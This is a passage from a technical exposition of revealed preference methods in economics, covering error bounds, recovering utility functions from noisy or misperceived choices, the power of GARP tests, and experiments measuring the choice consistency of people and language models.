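In data set C, their method puts the value of the extra half unit between 0.5 and 1. The range is wider than 0.75 to 1 because minimising total waste leaves the value of the third unit anywhere between 1 and 2.

In an example from Lanier and colleagues, a consumer buys 1 unit at a price of 1 and, on another occasion, 3 units at the same price. Both choices are optimal only if the second and third units together are worth exactly 2. The third unit is then worth at most 1 if utility is concave, but without that assumption it could be worth almost 2 and the second almost nothing. Concavity can't be tested with choices from linear budgets, so the tighter limit comes entirely from the assumption.

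The assumption of concavity can also be wrong. The shoe buyer described earlier values one shoe at 1 and a pair at 3, so at a price of 1.5 per shoe it might buy nothing one day and a pair the next. An observer who assumed concavity would conclude that a single shoe is worth at least 1.5 to the buyer.

Even concavity doesn't make every bound finite. If the only observation is a purchase of 1 unit at a price of 1, that unit could be worth any amount of 1 or more.

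### Gasoline demand

Allen and Rehbeck applied their bounds to American gasoline purchases, using data from the 2001 National Household Travel Survey that Blundell and colleagues had analysed in 2012. The survey gives each household's annual consumption, estimated from odometer readings and fuel efficiency, and the average price per gallon in its county, including tax.

Each household appears only once, so its choices can't contradict each other. Allen and Rehbeck therefore constructed a representative consumer with average income. After adjusting for other household characteristics, they estimated average consumption at each price, giving more weight to households with similar prices and incomes. A setting called the bandwidth controls how similar a household must be to count. They left out the lowest and highest 5 percent of prices, where these estimates are unreliable.

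For several natural bandwidths, estimated consumption rose with the price over part of the range, which contradicts the exact quasilinear model. Allen and Rehbeck found that a small error was enough to reconcile the estimates with the model. They then computed bounds for two bandwidths. The bounds on welfare, measured relative to the mean price of \$1.334 a gallon, were fairly narrow for both, as were the bounds on utility in 101 comparisons with the median quantity. They restricted these comparisons to quantities in the data because any other quantity would have had at least one infinite bound. The predicted quantities were less reliable because the width of their range varied noticeably with the bandwidth.

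The formulas suggest why. The limit on demand divides the error by the difference between the new price and an observed one, and gasoline prices differ by only a few cents between many counties. If the error is \$1 a year, a purchase observed at a price 10 cents below the new one still allows the new purchase to be up to 20 gallons larger. The same error adds only about a dollar per link to the limits on welfare.

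The application shows that the method works on real data, but it provides little evidence about how well households choose. The data set is a smoothed curve, so its minimal error depends on how much the curve slopes upwards, which is affected by the bandwidth. Averaging can also hide individual mistakes, as it did in the supermarket data. The narrow limits therefore apply to a hypothetical average consumer, and a tax might affect an actual household quite differently.

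### Will the next error be as small?

Allen and Rehbeck acknowledge that their main assumption is questionable when the new situation is very different from the old ones. We can test the assumption by leaving out one purchase and predicting it from the others.

In data set C, the first two purchases fit the model exactly. An observer who had seen only those would have assumed no error and predicted at least 3 units at a price of 1, but the agent bought 2. The prediction fails in a similar way when the second purchase is left out. Only the first purchase falls within its predicted range of 0 to 2.5 units.

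A prediction of this kind fails exactly when adding the missing purchase back raises the minimal error. This can happen only if the purchase belongs to every worst cycle, so the number of failures is at most the length of the shortest such cycle. If purchases arrive in random order and the worst cycle always contains two purchases, the chance that the next purchase raises the minimal error is at most 2 in $T + 1$ after $T$ purchases, or 2 percent after 99.

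So the assumption is reasonable for a long record and another ordinary shopping trip. It is less reasonable for a new tax, which may push prices well outside their past range. The amount of money an agent loses by making a mistake can also change with prices. For example, an agent with utility $2\sqrt{x}$ that always misreads the price by the same percentage loses a fixed share of its spending. Halving the price doubles its spending and therefore its loss, so an allowance based on the old prices would be too small.

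Other measures of error lead to different predictions. If each observation has its own error and the new observation's error is unlimited, any purchase is possible. If the total error must not increase, the new choice has to be exactly optimal, which removes the prediction wedge. For data set C at a price of 2.5, the predicted range then shrinks from between 0 and 8/3 to between 1 and 2. Allen and Rehbeck suggest that this restriction may suit an agent that optimised perfectly but whose purchases were recorded wrongly.

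A more cautious approach is to report how large the error could be before a conclusion fails. In data set C, the conclusion that the agent values 2 units more highly than 1 holds as long as the error is below 1.5, three times the minimum. The conclusion that a price cut from 3 to 2 can't hurt the agent fails as soon as the error exceeds 0.5. I would rely on the first conclusion but not the second.

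### Welfare comparisons in the budget model

Differences in utility have no meaning in the budget model, but we can still ask which rankings are the same under every utility function that fits the data. Varian showed in 1982 how to check this with linear inequalities. In *Empirical welfare economics*, Chambers and Echenique (2025) give an equivalent condition that is easier to interpret. They say that a bundle $x$ strictly bests a bundle $y$ if $x$ is a mixture of bundles that are all revealed preferred to $y$, at least one of them strictly. A bundle also counts as revealed preferred to $y$ if it contains at least as much of every good as one that is. They prove that every concave, increasing utility function that rationalises the data ranks $x$ above $y$ if and only if $x$ strictly bests $y$.

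In data set B, for example, the agent bought (4, 1) when (3.5, 0.5) was cheaper, and (2, 2) when (3.5, 0.5) cost the same. Revealed preference alone doesn't rank (3, 1.5) against (3.5, 0.5), but every concave utility function that fits the data ranks (3, 1.5) higher because it is halfway between the two bundles the agent bought. The two functions we constructed for this data set both give (3, 1.5) a utility of 6, and they give (3.5, 0.5) utilities of 4 and 4.5. They disagree about how (5, 0) compares with (2, 2), so neither of those bundles ranks strictly higher under every function that fits.

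Chambers and Echenique use the same idea for groups. An allocation, which gives each person a bundle, is Pareto efficient if redistributing the same goods can't make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. They show that an allocation is efficient for some concave and increasing utility functions that fit everyone's choices, unless another allocation uses no more of any good and, by the besting test, gives everyone a bundle at least as good and at least one person a strictly better one. Failing this condition is more informative than passing it, because an allocation that fails is inefficient whichever of these utility functions people have, while passing shows only that the data don't rule out efficiency.

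Two allocations can each pass the efficiency test even when no single set of preferences makes both efficient. In an example from Chambers and Echenique, nothing is known about person 1, while person 2's purchases imply that they prefer (1, 3) to (0, 4) and (3, 1) to (4, 0). The first allocation gives person 1 (1, 0) and person 2 (0, 4). It is efficient only if person 1 prefers (1, 0) to (0, 1), since otherwise the two could swap one unit of each good, leaving person 2 better off and person 1 no worse off. The second allocation gives them (0, 1) and (4, 0), and is efficient only if person 1 has the opposite preference. Chambers and Echenique have no complete test for several allocations in the budget model, because the marginal utility of money can differ between allocations, which makes the inequalities nonlinear. In the quasilinear model, the marginal utility of money is always 1, so a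 linear test works.

All these results require data that satisfy the model exactly. Chambers and Echenique note that violations are often small, but if there is even a small one, no utility function fits the data, so there are none to compare. To compare bundles for an agent that makes mistakes, an observer could start from Chen and colleagues' robust preferences, or use the quasilinear model and accept its assumption that income doesn't affect what the agent buys.

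## Recovering the true utility function from many observations

A range of utility functions usually fits a short record of purchases. As an observer collects more purchases, this range would ideally shrink to the agent's own utility function. Statisticians call an estimate consistent if it converges to the truth as the data grow. A good fit at every stage does not guarantee consistency.

Prices have to vary enough for different utility functions to lead to different choices. The observer also has to restrict which utility functions it considers, because a very flexible function can match every purchase so far and be wrong everywhere else. If the agent makes mistakes, the observer also needs a correct model of them.

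Data set A shows what happens when prices don't vary enough. Suppose the agent faces only the prices (1, 2) and (2, 1), equally often, and always buys the same bundle at each. Even after a million purchases, minimising total waste allows the bundle (1, 2) to be worth anything from 1 less to 1 more than the bundle (2, 1).

### Sampling prices densely

If the agent makes no mistakes, its purchases at sufficiently varied prices can largely determine its utility function. Eberhard and colleagues prove this for the budget model by fitting indirect utility functions. They assume that the observed price vectors come arbitrarily close to every point of a convex region with a nonempty interior, and that the purchases are bounded. They also assume that demand satisfies GARP, that the optimal bundles at any given prices form a convex set, and that if prices and purchases both converge, the limiting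 bundle is optimal at the limiting prices.

Because utility is ordinal in this model, functions fitted to increasingly long records could rank prices the same way without converging. Eberhard and colleagues therefore fix a reference price vector $e$. If the agent is as well off at prices $p$ as at $t$ times $e$, they set the indirect utility of $p$ to $-t$. For an agent with utility $\sqrt{x_1x_2}$ and $e = (1, 1)$, this gives $-\sqrt{p_1p_2}$. For example, the agent is as well off at prices (1, 4) as at prices (2, 2), so the indirect utility of (1, 4) is $-2$.

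With this scale, only one indirect utility function fits the agent's demand inside the region, apart from a convention about its value where it jumps. For each $m$, the observer can pick any function that fits the first $m$ observations, and the indifference curves of these functions converge to the true ones as $m$ grows. The highest and lowest functions that fit also converge to each other at almost every price vector. The inverse dual transform then gives a utility function for bundles in the range of the agent's purchases.

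The yardstick also solves a problem with Afriat's construction, which gives a convex indirect utility function for every finite record, even if no convex indirect utility function represents the agent's whole demand. Rescaling each fitted function lets the sequence approach a limit that isn't convex.

*A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti, 2026) gives a related result for randomly sampled budgets. Any demand function that fits enough observations must be close to the true one, provided neither function can change faster than a known rate. Both results require exact choices.

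### When preferences converge but utility functions do not

Even exact choices at a dense set of options are not enough to recover a preference if the observer allows too many possible preferences. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, imagine an experimenter, Alice, who offers a subject, Bob, one pair of options after another. The paper's online supplement, Chambers (2021), contains a counterexample in which Bob never makes a mistake. If Alice could see his choices from every pair in an infinite list, only his true preference would fit them all. But after any finite number of choices, some other preference also fits, and these preferences can converge to complete indifference as the number of choices grows.

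This can happen because a fitted preference only has to agree with Bob on the pairs he has seen, and may rank the options between them erratically. Requiring fitted preferences to respect "more is better" prevents this. Suppose Bob strictly prefers $x$ to $y$. If his preferences are continuous, he also prefers an option slightly worse than $x$ in every respect to one slightly better than $y$. Once Alice has offered him such a pair, every fitted preference that respects "more is better" must rank $x$ above $y$. With a dense set of options, she eventually gets every strict preference right.

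Mas-Colell proved a similar result in 1978 for consumers choosing from budgets. He assumed a limit on how sharply purchases can respond to income.

Recovering the preference still doesn't recover the utility function. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023), in *Recovering utility*, give an example with an agent that maximises expected utility $v$. Multiplying $v$ by a positive number or adding a constant leaves its choices unchanged, so the functions

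$$v^k = \beta^k + \frac{1}{k}v$$

all represent the same preference exactly, whatever the constants $\beta^k$. As $k$ grows, the part that depends on the options shrinks to nothing. Alice might try to prevent this by requiring every $v^k$ to have the same overall size, but $\beta^k$ can make up the difference. The sequence then converges to a constant function, which represents an agent that doesn't care about anything.

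Chambers and colleagues solve this problem by taking the prizes to be sums of money between $a$ and $b$ and setting $u(a) = 0$ and $u(b) = 1$. The utility of a sum $x$ is then the probability $q$ at which the agent is indifferent between receiving $x$ for certain and a lottery that pays $b$ with probability $q$ and $a$ otherwise. Preferences determine these probabilities, so if the fitted preferences converge to the true one, the utilities converge too.

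Monotonicity in money guarantees that a higher chance of $b$ is strictly better, so only one probability makes the agent indifferent. Chambers and colleagues extend the argument to agents that don't know the probabilities of events. If such an agent maximises expected utility, the estimates recover its beliefs as well as its attitude to risk.

The quasilinear model avoids the problem because it measures utility in money, so shrinking a fitted function towards a constant would change what the agent would buy.

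### Choices with random mistakes

Now suppose Bob sometimes picks the worse option but is more likely to pick the better one. Alice draws the pairs at random from the whole range of options. She doesn't need to know how likely Bob is to make a mistake, and the likelihood can vary from pair to pair. She selects the utility function that agrees with as many of his choices as possible.

To see why this works, suppose a candidate function ranks $y$ above $x$, but Bob prefers $x$. If preferences are continuous, the candidate is also wrong about many similar pairs. Alice will keep drawing such pairs, and Bob will usually choose the option the candidate ranks lower. In a long record, the candidate therefore matches fewer of his choices than the true function does.

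To make the utility numbers comparable, Chambers and colleagues define the utility of a bundle as the number $c$ for which the agent is indifferent between that bundle and $c$ units of each good. They prove that Alice's estimate converges to the true function if either all candidate utility functions share a bound on how fast they can change, or preferences are homothetic.

They also bound the error after $n$ choices. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, it is at most

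$$C\left(K\sqrt{\frac{h}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right)^{1/D},$$

where $C$ and $K$ are constants and $h$ measures the flexibility of the class of preferences. (It is the largest number of choices that the class can fit whatever those choices are.) For $d$ goods, the theorem gives $D = 2d$ for homothetic preferences and $D = d$ in the other setting, but the proof supports only $2d$ there as well. The bound therefore shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/(4d)}$. Halving it takes 256 times as many choices with two goods and 4,096 times as many with three. This is a guarantee for the worst case, and actual estimates may converge much faster.

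The bound assumes that Bob's probability of choosing the better option exceeds one half by some fixed margin, even when the two options are almost equally good. This is a strong assumption, because most people would choose each option about half the time in that case, as they do in the standard models of random choice. The 2019 paper shows that the estimated preference converges as long as the probability is above one half, with no fixed margin. Neither result covers an agent that reliably picks the worse option from certain pairs.

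Other methods make different assumptions about random mistakes. Dembo models an agent that chooses rationally but sometimes makes errors in carrying out its choice, and estimates the amount of error from the cycles in one person's revealed preferences. Liang allows for several underlying preferences as well as mistakes, and shows that the number of preferences can be recovered by looking for a small set that leaves few choices unexplained. Chambers and colleagues cite a 2022 manuscript by Ugarte, *Preference Recoverability from Inconsistent Choices*, which studies noisy choices from budgets.

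Eberhard, Schreider and colleagues (2009), in *Algorithms for Utility Function Approximation*, assume that the errors are in the recorded quantities. They look for small changes to the bundles that make Afriat's inequalities solvable without changing the cost of any bundle. To check the method, they added random errors to consistent data and compared those errors with the method's corrections. They listed as an open question whether a dense sample would lead to the right corrections. One difficulty is that many errors cause no violation of GARP and so give the method little to correct.

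### An agent that misreads prices

Lanier and colleagues study a quasilinear agent that chooses optimally given the prices it perceives, which may differ from the true ones. They prove that if perceived and true prices have the same distribution over the long run, the observer can recover the agent's utility function without seeing the perceived prices. The observer does this by minimising total waste, as in the finite problem whose solution equals the total money pump.

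The reason is short enough to give in full. Let $p$ be the true prices, $\tilde p$ the perceived prices and $x$ the purchase. For a candidate utility function $u$ with indirect utility $V$, the average waste is the average optimisation gap. If we write $E$ for the average over a very long record, then

$$E[V(p) + p \cdot x - u(x)] \ =\ E[V(\tilde p) + \tilde p \cdot x - u(x)] \ +\ E[(p - \tilde p) \cdot x].$$

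The two sides are equal because $V(p)$ and $V(\tilde p)$ have the same average when $p$ and $\tilde p$ have the same distribution. The last term doesn't depend on $u$. The first term on the right is the agent's average waste at the prices it perceived. This is never negative and is zero for the true utility function, so no candidate has a lower average waste than the true function. The minimum also equals the amount the agent actually wastes, whereas in general it is only a lower bound on that amount.

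An agent with out-of-date information can satisfy the condition. Suppose prices have no long-run trend and the agent always uses the prices from $k$ periods ago. Over a long record, it perceives the same prices as it faces, only later. The agent also satisfies the condition if it updates its prices irregularly, as long as the timing of the updates does not depend on the prices, or if it remembers an old price and guesses the current one by drawing at random from the prices that could have followed.

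Lanier and colleagues calculate the waste for prices that follow

$$p^t = (1 - \alpha)\bar p + \alpha p^{t-1} + \text{a random shock},$$

where $\bar p$ is the average price vector and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how slowly prices change. Let $S$ be how much the agent would save per purchase by buying its bundles in the cheapest order instead of ignoring prices altogether. If its true utility function is strictly concave, an agent that uses prices from $k$ periods ago wastes $(1 - \alpha^k)S$. With $\alpha = 0.9$, using last period's prices wastes only a tenth of $S$. With $\alpha = 0$, old prices contain no information about current ones, so the agent wastes all of it.

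### Conditions for a unique answer

The true utility function minimises average waste, as shown above, but other functions might too. Lanier and colleagues consider only utility functions that are concave and never fall when quantities rise, and assume that the agent's own function is one of these. They also assume that the process generating the data stays the same over time and that events far apart in time are nearly independent, so that a long record is representative.

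If the agent can buy any quantity of each good, the theorem requires its purchases to fill a connected region without gaps. More precisely, the distribution of purchases must have a positive density on the interior of its support, which must be nonempty and connected. All functions that minimise average waste then differ only by a constant inside that region. If we set the utility of one bundle there to zero, the estimates converge to the true utility of every other bundle inside the region. The theorem does not cover bundles outside it.

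These conditions fail if the agent picks from a short list of bundles, so Lanier and colleagues prove a separate result for that case. It instead requires the distribution of prices to have connected support, which means that the price vectors can't fall into separate clusters with a gap between them.

Data set A shows why both results need varied data. An agent that mixed up the two price lists perceives the true prices in swapped order, which satisfies the condition on perceived prices. The mix-up makes both purchases optimal but doesn't determine $d$, the extra money that (1, 2) is worth to the agent.

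To determine $d$, we need prices in between. Suppose the agent must choose one of the two bundles each time, and the extra cost of (1, 2) is uniformly distributed between $-1$ and $1$. The agent buys (1, 2) whenever the extra cost it perceives is below $d$. Since perceived prices have the same distribution as true ones, this happens a fraction $(1 + d)/2$ of the time. If the agent buys (1, 2) three quarters of the time, $d$ must be 0.5.

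Now suppose the extra cost is never between $-0.5$ and $0.5$. Any $d$ in that range would lead the agent to buy (1, 2) half the time, so the observer couldn't tell these values apart. The condition on prices rules out gaps like this.

The calculation of $d$, like the method in general, uses only the distribution of prices and the distribution of purchases, not which bundle the agent bought at which price. This is because average waste depends on $u$ only through the average of $V(p)$ and the average of $u(x)$. An observer could shuffle the purchases among the dates and recover the same utility function. For the same reason, a trader who knows only these two distributions can earn as much per purchase in the long run as one who foresees every purchase.

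This makes the method robust to stale prices, but its result then depends mostly on the assumption about perceived prices. An agent that ignores prices and picks (1, 2) at random three quarters of the time would also appear to value it at 0.5 more than (2, 1). If true prices are independent from one period to the next, the purchases of an agent that uses last period's prices are also unrelated to current prices. The observer could distinguish the two agents by checking whether purchases respond to last period's prices, but minimising total waste does not include this check.

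### A price that always looks 20 percent too high

Suppose there is one good and the agent always perceives its price as 20 percent too high. Perceived and true prices then have different distributions, so the theorem doesn't apply. The agent maximises $u(x) - 1.2px$. Dividing by 1.2 doesn't change which quantity is best, so it behaves as if it maximised

$$\frac{u(x)}{1.2} - px.$$

An agent that perceives prices correctly and has utility $u/1.2$ would make exactly these choices. The data therefore pass the quasilinear test, the minimal error is zero, and no trader can make money from the agent. If prices vary enough, the estimate converges to $u/1.2$, up to a constant. It understates every difference in utility by a sixth, and more observations make the observer more confident in the estimate without correcting this error.

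With $u(x) = 2\sqrt{x}$ and a price of 1, for example, the agent should buy 1 unit but buys only about 0.69. It loses 0.028, or almost 3 percent of what it should have spent, while the observer concludes that it loses nothing. The observer also misjudges price changes. A cut from 2 to 1 makes the agent better off by 0.49, but the observer estimates the gain at 0.35. If someone told the agent the true price, the observer would even conclude that this had made it worse off. The observer still predicts the agent's purchases accurately, as long as the agent keeps making the same mistake.

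With two goods, the result depends on whether they interact. Suppose the agent misreads only the price of good 1. If its utility is $f(x_1) + g(x_2)$, it chooses each quantity separately, and the observer recovers $f(x_1)/1.2 + g(x_2)$. The data still don't reveal the error, but the recovered utility understates the value of good 1 relative to good 2.

If the goods are substitutes or complements, the bias does have a detectable effect on purchases. When a quasilinear agent optimises exactly and its indirect utility is smooth, the price of good 1 must affect purchases of good 2 by the same amount as the price of good 2 affects purchases of good 1. Misreading one price breaks this symmetry. Suppose that when the agent perceives a price rise of 1 for either good, it buys 2 fewer units of that good and 1 more unit of the other. The table compares how purchases respond to a rise of 1 in each true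 price with the responses implied by the utility function that minimises average waste. It assumes that true prices are spread evenly over a disc of radius 0.5 around (1, 1).

| Response to a price rise of 1 | Without misreading | Actual | Implied by the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good 1, when its own price rises | −2 | −2.4 | −2.35 |
| Good 2, when its own price rises | −2 | −2 | −2.05 |
| Good 2, when the price of good 1 rises | 1 | 1.2 | 1.11 |
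| Good 1, when the price of good 2 rises | 1 | 1 | 1.11 |

The estimate restores the symmetry by spreading the distortion over both goods, so it is also slightly wrong about good 2, even though the agent reads good 2's price correctly. The distortion also leaves very little trace in the data. The estimated waste is about 0.0003 per purchase, while the agent actually loses about 0.04.

*Semi-Parametric Approach to Behavioral Biases* (Seror, 2024) proposes using inconsistencies in choice data to remove the biases that explain them, such as inattention, before fitting a utility function. That could help when a bias makes choices inconsistent, but with one good there is no inconsistency to use. The same purchases fit an agent with utility $u$ that overestimates prices by 20% and an agent with utility $u/1.2$ that perceives them correctly. An observer needs other evidence to distinguish the two,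 such as the agent's report of what it thinks the good costs.

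## Judging whether a good fit means anything

The agent that misread every price as 20 percent higher than it was still earned a perfect score. An agent with no preferences can earn one too, if nearly any choices from its budgets would pass the test. A small error is therefore evidence of a utility function only if other behaviour would probably have produced a larger error. The power of a test is the probability that it rejects the model when some specified other behaviour, such as choosing at random, generated the data.

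### Budgets that cannot reveal a mistake

Suppose an agent spends 4 at prices (1, 1) and later spends 12 at prices (1, 2). Every bundle that costs 12 on the second occasion contains at least 6 units in total, but the agent could afford only 4 units on the first, so it could not have bought its second bundle then. No revealed preference cycle can form, and the data satisfy GARP even if the agent chose both bundles at random. Household data often have this problem, because incomes grow over the years while relative prices change little, so the budget lines move outwards without crossing.

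The quasilinear test still has some power here. It requires that the agent not buy more of good 2 when its price rises from 1 to 2. An agent that picks a random point on each budget line breaks this rule two-thirds of the time.

The budgets in data set A do cross, at the bundle with 5/3 units of each good. An agent violates GARP only if it buys less than 5/3 units of the cheaper good on both budgets. A random point on either line falls in that range a third of the time, so a random chooser violates GARP only one time in nine. If it faced each budget ten times, it would violate GARP 97 percent of the time, because it would need to land in that range only once on each line.

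### Comparing with random choices

Stephen Bronars proposed this kind of comparison in 1987. The observer simulates agents that choose at random from the budgets the real agent faced and counts how many violate GARP.

Data set A has a cost-efficiency index of 0.8, and in the same simulation 96 percent of random choosers do at least as well. To score below 0.8 on those two budgets, an agent must buy less than 1 unit of the cheaper good both times, which a random chooser does only 4 percent of the time.

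Reinhard Selten suggested combining the two numbers into one measure, predictive success, which Timothy Beatty and Ian Crawford applied to revealed preference tests in 2011. It is the share of agents that pass minus the share of all possible behaviour that would pass. It is close to 1 when everyone passes a test that almost no other behaviour would pass, and 0 when the budgets never cross, because then all behaviour passes. The agent in data set A fails a test that 8/9 of possible choices pass, so its predictive success is −0.89. Relaxing the test helps little if random choices also pass more often. If we accept any index of 0.8 or more, the agent passes, but so does 96 percent of possible behaviour, and predictive success rises only to 0.04.

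Uniformly random choice is a weak benchmark, since hardly anyone chooses that way. Some researchers instead draw the simulated choices from those that other subjects made. But no set of budgets gives the test any power against an agent that always spends half its money on each good. That agent never compares two bundles, yet it buys exactly what an agent with utility $\sqrt{x_1x_2}$ would buy, so it satisfies GARP on every set of budgets.

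### Experiments on people

Experimenters can choose budgets that cross often in the laboratory. In *Consistency and Heterogeneity of Individual Behavior under Uncertainty*, Choi, Fisman and colleagues (2007) showed subjects budget lines on a screen and had them choose a point on each. Each point divided the subject's wealth between two risky assets. Each subject made 50 choices, which is enough to test each person separately.

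Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave the task to 1,182 adults from an online panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. De Clippel and Rozen later reanalysed their choices. Each subject divided points between two accounts on 25 budget lines, and one account, picked with equal chances, determined the payment. The computer drew the lines at random from those that crossed at least one axis between 50 and 100 points and neither axis beyond 100.

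According to conference slides by Silverman (2015), one of the experimenters, the average index was 0.881 and the median 0.930. A quarter of the subjects scored 0.998 or more, but another quarter scored below 0.81, including a tenth of all subjects who scored below 0.68.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) simulated random choosers on 25 two-good budgets in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, and 99.9 percent of them violated GARP. The random choosers also scored lower than 347 Americans in a parallel experiment, whose average scores ranged from 0.963 to 0.985 depending on the kind of goods. So 25 budgets are enough to tell most people from random choosers, although a Dutch subject with a score of 0.68 might be hard to distinguish from one.

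Dutch subjects who scored one standard deviation higher also had 15 to 19 percent more household wealth, even after the researchers accounted for income, education and occupation. This correlation suggests, but can't prove, that the index measures an ability people use outside the experiment. In the 2013 working paper, Choi and colleagues acknowledge that some people may be consistent because they use a simple rule to cope with a complex problem. If so, their choices may not reveal their actual preferences.

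With three goods, choices can violate GARP even when no pair of them does, so the test is more demanding. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analysed 154 subjects who each made 50 choices among three assets. Each asset paid off in a different state of the world. Subjects knew that one state had a probability of 1/3, but knew only the combined probability of the other two. Only 20 subjects, or 13 percent, satisfied GARP. A quarter had at least 262 revealed preference cycles, and a tenth had more than 100,000. Yet the median index was 0.964, and about nine in ten subjects scored above 0.86. A few slightly inconsistent choices can create a huge number of cycles, so counting cycles greatly exaggerates the size of the mistakes.

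The scores hardly changed when the probabilities were known. In an otherwise identical experiment with 168 subjects, the median was 0.968.

Some subjects came close to maximising a utility function but were far from maximising expected utility. One scored 0.943 on the general test but only 0.660 when Dembo and colleagues required expected utility with equal probabilities. Of all subjects, 29 percent scored above 0.9 on this narrower test. The share rose to 68 percent when the utility function could also allow for ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown probabilities.

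Some of that improvement is automatic, because a more flexible model can never fit worse. Dembo and colleagues therefore compared the real subjects with simulated ones who chose at random but fitted the stricter model, with a single set of probabilities, equally well. Allowing for ambiguity aversion improved the fit more for the real subjects than for the simulated ones. This shows that the real subjects departed from the stricter model in the way ambiguity aversion predicts, which a comparison with uniformly random choosers could not have shown.

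### Experiments on language models

The 2023 study by Chen, Liu and colleagues mainly tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, the language model that then powered ChatGPT. They asked it to divide 100 points between two goods at 25 random sets of prices, and repeated this 100 times in each of four settings: two risky assets, money today or in a month, money for itself or another person, and meat or tomatoes. The average index was between 0.997 and 0.999, higher than the average for the 347 people. In the risky setting, 95 of the 100 runs satisfied GARP, compared with 0.1 percent of random choosers, so predictive success was about 0.95.

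They also checked whether the model bought relatively less of a good when its relative price was higher, and found an almost perfect relationship. The rule of spending half on each good would pass this check perfectly. However, the utility functions they fitted imply that GPT-3.5 shifted spending towards the cheaper good, so it was not simply using that rule.

The model's choices became less consistent when the researchers changed how they presented the task. Changing the price format from "1 point = X units" to "Y points = 1 unit" left the budgets the same, but lowered the average index to about 0.9 in three of the settings and to 0.698 for dividing money with another person. In that last setting, the model tended to give more to whichever person was more expensive to pay. Offering 11 options from each budget line instead of a free choice lowered the averages to between 0.78 and 0.91. Rewording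 affected people too, but less.

Chen, Liu and colleagues suspect that phrases such as "50-50 split" are so common in the training text that the model chooses the midpoint when a task looks unfamiliar. That can't be the whole explanation, because a model that always split its points evenly would score 1. This model scored 0.698, so it must have switched between rules.

Newer models did better. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the risky and social tasks with two large models and two small ones. In the standard version, the model answered one question at a time with its earlier answers in context. The table gives the average index for the risky task, then for the social task.

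| Model | Standard version | All 25 questions in one prompt | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000, 0.994 | 0.999, 1.000 | 1.000, 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000, 0.999 | 1.000, 1.000 | 1.000, 0.994 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953, 0.968 | 0.841, 0.756 | 0.853, 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980, 0.994 | 0.739, 0.889 | 0.902, 0.916 |

Random choosers scored significantly lower than all four models in the standard version. Changing the format made almost no difference to the large models' scores but lowered the small models' scores by up to 0.24. Telling a model to act as someone of a particular age, sex or occupation had no significant effect on its index.

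The large models' scores are too close to 1 to compare the models with each other, and later studies have looked for inconsistency elsewhere. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between assets described by their expected return and risk. The models ranked the assets almost perfectly consistently and preferred higher returns and lower risk. But how strongly a model favoured an option could change when the option moved to a different place in the menu, or when the menu gained a third option that was plainly worse than one of the others. These shifts changed the model's choice only when it was nearly indifferent.

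The wording of a prompt can greatly change a model's choices. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 always chose the safe option when the prompt described the outcomes as gains, but only 38 percent of the time when it described them as losses. Across six models from 2024 and 2025, the gap ranged from 27 to 79 percentage points. Giving the models access to four cards with further information reduced GPT-4.1's gap from 62 points to 4, but GPT-4o-mini's grew from 60 to 66. An observer who used only the gain wording would have found GPT-4.1 perfectly consistent, because its inconsistency shows up only when the two sets of choices are compared.

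Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models' preferences extend to new cases. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable. A model then chose between each version and 30 unrelated outcomes. If its preferences are coherent, a better version should win at least as often as a worse one against the same alternative. Without reasoning, the standard GPT-5.4 model met this condition in 41 percent of cases, and the smallest model in the family in 25 percent. With reasoning, the figures were 59 and 58 percent. The medium-sized model did best in both conditions, reaching 74 percent with reasoning, so size alone did not produce coherence.

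This test can be uninformative in the same way as a test on budgets that never cross. If the unrelated outcome is so bad that all seven versions beat it every time, the model passes however it ranks the versions, so some passes may mean little. But one small dip is enough to fail.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says the results of revealed preference tests on language models depend on the prompt, model, version and domain. It also notes that the theory assumes a single agent choosing from explicit budgets. If a model's choices are consistent within each of two prompt wordings but not across them, the model may be better described as two agents. The consistency score under either wording does not predict what the model will do under a third.

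### Consistency as a training signal

Developers could use these tests to train models as well as evaluate them. In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), Andrews proposes generating budgets at random, asking a model to choose from them, and penalising it by 1 minus its cost-efficiency index. This requires no human feedback, because the index depends only on the model's answers.

Testing choices against GARP doesn't require deciding which preferences the model should have, because Afriat's theorem guarantees that some utility function fits any choices that satisfy GARP. Once the choices pass, no further test of them could show that they conflict with utility maximisation. But the guarantee covers only those choices, and the penalty for violating GARP would be zero whatever the model chose if the budgets never crossed.

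The index can equal 1 even when GARP fails, as in data set D. Andrews shows that this has zero probability if prices are independent draws from continuous distributions, the model always spends its whole budget, and each choice depends only on its own prices and budget. For the bundle $x^s$ to cost exactly what the model spent in observation $t$, the price vector $p^t$ would have to lie on one line (or plane, with more goods), and a continuous draw has zero probability of landing there. Without such ties, every link in a revealed preference cycle is strict, so a violation always pushes the index below 1. A conversation that includes earlier answers doesn't meet the last condition, because later choices can depend on earlier prices.

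Andrews would count inconsistent choices between two descriptions of the same problem as a violation, so the training could also aim to reduce sensitivity to wording. He suggests fixing the model's role within each batch of questions, because it isn't clear that a model playing an economist should choose like one playing a biotechnology expert. He also expects the penalty to be more useful with more than two goods, where consistency is harder to achieve. It is easy to ask a model thousands of questions, whereas a human subject would tire.

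The penalty is still a proposal, but related training has worked. Andrews reports that Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, improved a forecasting model's predictions of consumer choices by training it on artificial data that satisfied GARP. Predicting consumers' choices better is different from making the model's own choices consistent. Buchanan and Foster changed a model's own choices by training it to match chosen levels of risk aversion, but they had to specify the utility function, which Andrews's method doesn't require.

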